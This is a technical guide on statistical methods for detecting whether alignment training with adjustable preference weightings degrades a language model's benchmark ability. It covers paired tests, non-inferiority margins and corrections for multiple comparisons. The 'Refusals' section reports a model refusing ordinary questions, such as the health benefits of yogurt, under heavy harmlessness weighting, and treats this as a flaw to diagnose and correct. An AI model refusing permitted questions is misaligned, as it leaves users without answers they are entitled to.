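The benchmarks should include tests that require written answers, such as GSM8K, IFEval and HumanEval, as well as multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Ordinary alignment often lowers scores on written-answer tests several times as much as on multiple-choice tests, so a suite of only multiple-choice tests could miss most of a loss.

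The reference model also has to score well enough to have something to lose. Kim and Lee's GPQA scores all lie between 21% and 30%, and random guessing among four options gives 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores

k + (1 − k)/4

At a score of 25%, k is zero, so the test can't show a loss of knowledge. Even at higher scores, a model that forgets 4% of the answers loses only 3 points.

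Before comparing the trained models, it helps to check that the test can tell a loss from no loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a design by Kaplan (2026) that includes two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and positive controls, where a difference is known to exist. The developer could run one specialist through the test twice, then compare it with a copy whose parameters are stored at much lower precision.

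Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Storing its parameters in four bits each lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Rerunning the unchanged model with the same command changed whether its answer was correct on 1.3% of questions, and changing the hardware or serving software did so on 2.4% to 2.8%. These changes occurred even with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, because small rounding differences can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Kim and colleagues' claim that greedy decoding eliminates randomness from their benchmark scores therefore seems too strong. All the models in a comparison should run on the same hardware and software.

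### How large a gap chance can produce

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so its score has a sampling error. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the typical size of that error, called the standard error, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is 1.1 points. GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, has only 198 questions, so its standard error at 50% accuracy is 3.6 points.

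The difference between two scores has a larger error than either score. If two models answered separate sets of GSM8K problems, the standard error of the difference would be 1.1 × √2, or about 1.6 points. A gap is significant at the usual 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 points here.

Two models that answer the same questions allow a more precise comparison, because a hard question tends to defeat both. Let b be the number of questions that only the specialist gets right and c the number that only the conditioned model gets right. The loss is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

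√(b + c) / n

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't add to the standard error. If the models disagree on 10% of GSM8K problems, the standard error falls to 0.87 points and a gap of 1.7 points is enough.

The last column below uses the rule from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) that a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance | True loss detected 80% of the time |
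|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, unpaired | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K, paired, 20% disagreement | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, paired, 10% disagreement | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, unpaired | 5.0 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, paired, 10% disagreement | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 |

Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of McNemar's 1947 paired test. When only one of two equally accurate models gets a question right, it is equally likely to be either one, like a fair coin toss. Suppose the specialist alone solves 76 GSM8K problems and the conditioned model alone solves 56. A fair coin gives 76 or more heads in 132 tosses about 4.9% of the time, so the conditioned model's 1.5-point loss is just significant at the 5% level in a test that looks only for losses.

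The rate of disagreement doesn't show whether a model got worse. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, one low-precision version of Llama changed 8.7% of its scores without losing accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points. Equal scores don't prove that two models have the same abilities, either. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had exactly equal accuracy in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those 145. In the most extreme case, on one MMLU subject, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

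Results can be paired across models only if the result for every question is saved with an identifier that links it across models. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an equivalence test based on three averages per condition, because its stored results for individual questions lacked these identifiers. Singh also found public leaderboard entries where the original and compressed models had answered different sets of questions.

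#### Repeated answers and repeated training

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends sampling several answers to each question. How much this helps depends on why the two models' results differ. Suppose a specialist and a conditioned model have the same chance of solving each problem and disagree on 10% of problems only because their sampled answers vary. Averaging four answers per problem would then halve the standard error, from 0.87 to 0.44 points. If each model instead solves the same problems every time, but the two models solve different ones, repeated answers won't help, and the developer needs more problems. The developer can check which case is closer by running one specialist twice with different samples. If the two runs disagree on 8% of problems, most of the 10% is sampling noise.

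Variation between training runs adds another error. With S runs of each model and a standard deviation of s points between runs, the average gap has a standard error of

s · √(2/S)

For s = 1 and three seeds, this is 0.8 points, about as large as the paired error on GSM8K. Estimates of s from so few runs are unreliable, and the standard small-sample correction raises the gap needed for significance from 1.6 to 2.3 points, before counting error from the choice of questions. Eight seeds would reduce the required gap to 1.1 points. Adding the variances from questions and training runs slightly overestimates the total, because it counts some of the noise in individual answers twice.

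Leaving out a source of variation makes results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A standard error reported as 0.9 points would then actually be between 1.5 and 2.3 points.

### Testing whether a loss is small enough to accept

When a test finds no significant drop in ability, the drop may be zero or the test may be too small to detect it. For example, two models could get the same score on GPQA Diamond even though only one of them is right on 10% of the questions. That result is compatible with a true loss of 3.7 points, so it would be wrong to report that conditioning caused no loss.

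A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and the conditioned model passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. With a margin of 2 points at the 5% level, it passes if

observed loss + 1.645 × standard error < 2

On GSM8K at 10% disagreement, the second term is 1.43 points, so the observed loss must be below 0.57 points. This means the conditioned model can give at most seven fewer correct answers than the specialist on the 1,319 questions.

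The table applies the rule to several results. In the last row, Kübler and colleagues' Llama model ran its attention calculations at reduced precision. "Detected" means significant in a test for losses only.

| Result | Observed loss | Standard error | Upper limit on the loss | Loss detected | Passes at 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7 fewer correct | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.96 | No | Yes |
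| GSM8K, 13 fewer correct | 1.0 | 0.87 | 2.4 | No | No |
| GSM8K, 26 fewer correct | 2.0 | 0.87 | 3.4 | Yes | No |
| GPQA Diamond, equal scores | 0.0 | 2.25 | 3.7 | No | No |
| Llama at reduced precision, 25,282 questions | 0.8 | 0.19 | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |

If a model gets 13 fewer problems right, the result establishes neither a loss nor a pass, and the report should say that the test was too small. Many published comparisons are probably inconclusive in the same way. In the newer of Singh's two collections of compressed models, 78% of the comparisons could neither detect a loss nor establish equivalence within 2 points.

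The Llama model has the opposite result, a loss that is almost certainly real but smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, calls a similar result "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". That description depends on the margin, and *NOLLI*'s margin of 10 points is much too wide for judging a conditioned model.

Someone who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always find one that the model passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* therefore uses a limit calculated from the data to rule out larger effects, but doesn't claim equivalence. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found no numerical margin declared in advance for any of them.

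The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing, when there is no true loss, is

n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) / m )² × d

where m is the margin and d the rate of disagreement, both as fractions. At a 2-point margin and 10% disagreement, this gives about 1,550 questions, slightly more than GSM8K has. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. Singh uses this formula for two-sided equivalence tests, which also have to rule out a gain as large as the margin. Those need about 39% more questions for the same 80% chance, but the formula is correct for non-inferiority.

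Singh found a typical disagreement of 7.7% on GSM8K, but a quarter of the comparisons exceeded 19.8%. Those models were compressed copies of one another, and two models with separate fine-tuning may well disagree more. At 20% disagreement, the test would need about 3,100 problems. The developer could combine GSM8K with other mathematics tests, sample several answers per problem, or accept a 3-point margin, which lowers the requirement to about 1,400 problems.

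The formula also assumes that the true loss is zero. If the true loss were 1 point, half the margin, a conditioned model would pass on GSM8K only about 31% of the time at 10% disagreement, so failing the test is weak evidence that a loss is unacceptable.

### False alarms across many weightings

Testing more weightings makes a false alarm more likely. If conditioning causes no loss and the developer runs independent tests at eleven weightings, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one finds a loss is

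1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

Tests at neighbouring weightings aren't independent, since they use the same questions and the same trained model, so the true chance is probably lower than 43%, but still well above 5%.

Picking out the worst weighting also tends to exaggerate the loss. If no weighting caused a true loss and each measurement had a standard error of 0.87 points, the largest of eleven independent observed losses would still average 1.4 points. A developer who reports the worst weighting without correcting for this selection will nearly always report some damage, even when there is none. One remedy is to find the worst weighting on half the questions and measure its loss on the other half.

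Another is to require stronger evidence from each test. Holm's method sorts the eleven p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no loss. The smallest has to be below 0.05/11, the next below 0.05/10, and so on, and the method stops at the first one that misses its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. On GSM8K at 10% disagreement, it raises the loss needed for significance at the first weighting from 1.4 to 2.3 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison a user runs, so leaving uninteresting ones out of a report doesn't weaken the correction.

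A claim that the loss is acceptable at every weighting requires the model to pass a non-inferiority test at each one. This requirement makes a false claim less likely without any correction for multiple tests, but it also makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. On GSM8K at 10% disagreement, a conditioned model with no loss passes at one weighting about 74% of the time. If the tests were independent, it would pass at all three weightings about 41% of the time and at all eleven about 4% of the time.

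It therefore makes sense to choose the two extreme weightings and the central one as the main tests in advance, and to use the others only to look for patterns. For an overall test, the developer can average the gap between the specialist and conditioned models across the weightings for each question, which gives one result per question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to more than two models with repeated-measures analysis of variance. The developer could apply the same analysis to the gaps at each weighting to test whether the loss of ability from conditioning varies between weightings.

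Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine benchmark results into one decision. Pooling all the questions works best when a small loss affects every benchmark, while a test based on the largest standardised drop works best when only one benchmark suffers. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values, falls between them. All three methods assume that each benchmark has different questions, so they don't apply directly when several weightings are tested on the same questions. In that case, the developer can estimate the error by repeatedly drawing questions at random, keeping each question's results at all weightings together. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this for questions with several paraphrases, keeping the results for all paraphrases of a question together.

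Running these tests on large benchmarks takes a lot of compute. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Nearly half the questions gave the same result every time. When they dropped those stable questions, the remaining ones still included 86% to 89% of the questions whose scores later changed when they reduced the model's precision. But fine-tuning could damage a skill that looked stable under small random changes, so a developer should use the full set for the main tests.

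### Lost ability or changed behaviour

A drop in score that remains after these tests is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still not be a loss of ability. For example, in Kim and Lee's GSM8K results, plain DPO and the two methods that add scores to the training, CDPO and RA-DPO, often differ from each other by several points, though none of the three falls far below the reference model.

| Model | Before | Plain DPO | CDPO | RA-DPO |
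|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.25 | 61.41 | 62.25 | 57.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.38 | 75.66 | 68.99 | 76.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.87 | 69.45 | 64.82 | 64.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.61 | 72.48 | 70.51 | 71.04 |

On average, CDPO scores 3.1 points below plain DPO, and RA-DPO scores 2.4 points below. Four of the eight gaps exceed 4 points, while the choice of questions would usually produce gaps of up to roughly 3.5 points, even in an unpaired comparison. Conditioning therefore seems to have reduced ability here, although the same methods differed by only 0.3 points on IFEval.

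Learning rates and answer format could also explain these results. On the first three models, CDPO and RA-DPO trained with a learning rate five to ten times as high as plain DPO's. On Llama-3.1-8B, where all three used the same rate, the gaps are only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Answer format may matter even more. Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.38 in Kim and Lee's tests before they trained it, but 81.7 in Lan and colleagues' tests and 84.08 in Kim and colleagues'. Kim and Lee gave no worked examples and extracted the answers with a fixed text pattern, so plain DPO could have beaten CDPO on this model by correcting the format of the model's answers more often.

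#### Format

The easiest check is to rescore the saved responses with a more lenient rule, such as accepting any clearly stated final number. In a small study of one model on GSM8K, Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. But a lenient rule can extract an intermediate result instead of the answer, so someone should read a sample of the responses on which the two rules disagree.

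Rescoring can't help when the format has changed how the model solves a problem, for instance when it gives a number without any working. Putting the same few worked examples in every model's prompt shows the models the kind of answer the test requires. If the gap between the specialist and the conditioned model then disappears, the conditioned model can probably still do the mathematics. If the gap remains with both lenient scoring and examples, lost ability becomes more likely.

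The strict score without examples still matters, because it is closer to what users get. A developer should report both.

#### Length

A model that learned to be brief may skip steps it needs, and one that learned to be thorough may reach the output limit before it answers. The developer should record the average response length and the share of responses that hit the limit, then repeat the test with a higher limit and an explicit request for full working. Comparing only responses of similar length is less informative because harder problems tend to need longer answers, so the two models would no longer be answering comparable questions.

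#### Refusals

A heavy weight on harmlessness can make a model refuse ordinary questions, as Lee and colleagues found with the health benefits of yogurt. Most scoring rules count a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose the two models produce these results at (0, 1):

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 78% | 20% | 2% | 79.6% |
| Conditioned model | 74% | 19% | 7% | 79.6% |

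The conditioned model scores 4 points lower overall, but it is just as accurate on the questions it answers. That accuracy could be misleading if the model refuses mainly hard questions, so it is fairer to compare the two models only on questions both attempted. Rerunning the refused questions at (1, 0), a weighting that allows answers, shows whether the model can answer them.

If accuracy holds up when the test only compares the probabilities the model gives the answer options, but falls on the same questions when the model has to write an answer, the likely cause is refusals or formatting. Refusals still make the model less useful to users, and conditioning may have caused them if the specialist for that weighting refuses less often.

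#### The preference text

When the weighting is text in the prompt, the conditioned model receives a different prompt from the reference model and the specialists, and that alone can change its score. Kim and Lee gave the prompt from their own method, which lists four requested scores, to a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with plain DPO. Its accuracy on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA rose from 34.80 to 38.80. Its score on a small honesty test fell from 54.10 to 49.18, which seems to be a difference of only about three questions.

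The check is to run every model with and without the text that states the weighting. Suppose the specialist scores 79 without the text and 77 with it, and the conditioned model scores 77 with it. The conditioned model scores 2 points lower when each model gets its usual prompt, but the two score the same when both get the text. The text distracts both models equally, and training for many weightings has done no extra damage. Users still lose the 2 points when the weighting is in the prompt, but a design that uses adapters would avoid that loss.

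### From the pattern of results to a remedy

Several causes can act at once, so it is best to start with the explanations that can be checked without new training. Each remedy then needs its own test on fresh questions or seeds, because choosing a remedy for raising one benchmark score is another case of picking the best of many results.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
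| The data rule out neither zero loss nor a loss larger than the margin | Too few questions or training runs | Add questions, sampled answers or seeds before changing the model |
| The gap closes with lenient scoring or worked examples | Changed answer format | Fix the test prompt, or add correctly formatted answers to the training data |
| The gap closes with a higher output limit or a request for full working | Changed response length | Adjust the limit, or correct a reward that favours the wrong length |
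| Accuracy is equal on questions that both models attempt | More refusals | Add harmless questions to training and correct the harmlessness reward |
| The reference model and the specialist also lose points when given the preference text | The prompt itself | Shorten the text, or set the weighting through adapters |
| The conditioned model does badly only when no weighting is given | Training never covered that case | Set a default weighting, train on prompts without one, or switch the adapters off |
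| The conditioned model and the specialist fall equally far below the reference model | Alignment tax | Change the preference data, shorten training, or penalise drift on general prompts |
| The conditioned model loses more only at an extreme weighting, where its KL divergence is also higher | Excess drift | Set a KL target for that weighting |
| The conditioned model loses more only at middle weightings | Larger active adapters, or conflict between the rewards | Compare it with a specialist that has the same adapters |
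| The conditioned model loses more at every weighting, at equal reward and after all the checks | Interference or too little capacity | Try larger or separate adapters, then a penalty on general prompts; if the loss remains, use specialists |
| The conditioned model loses nothing but has gained little reward | Too little training | Train it until its reward is close to the specialist's, then test again |
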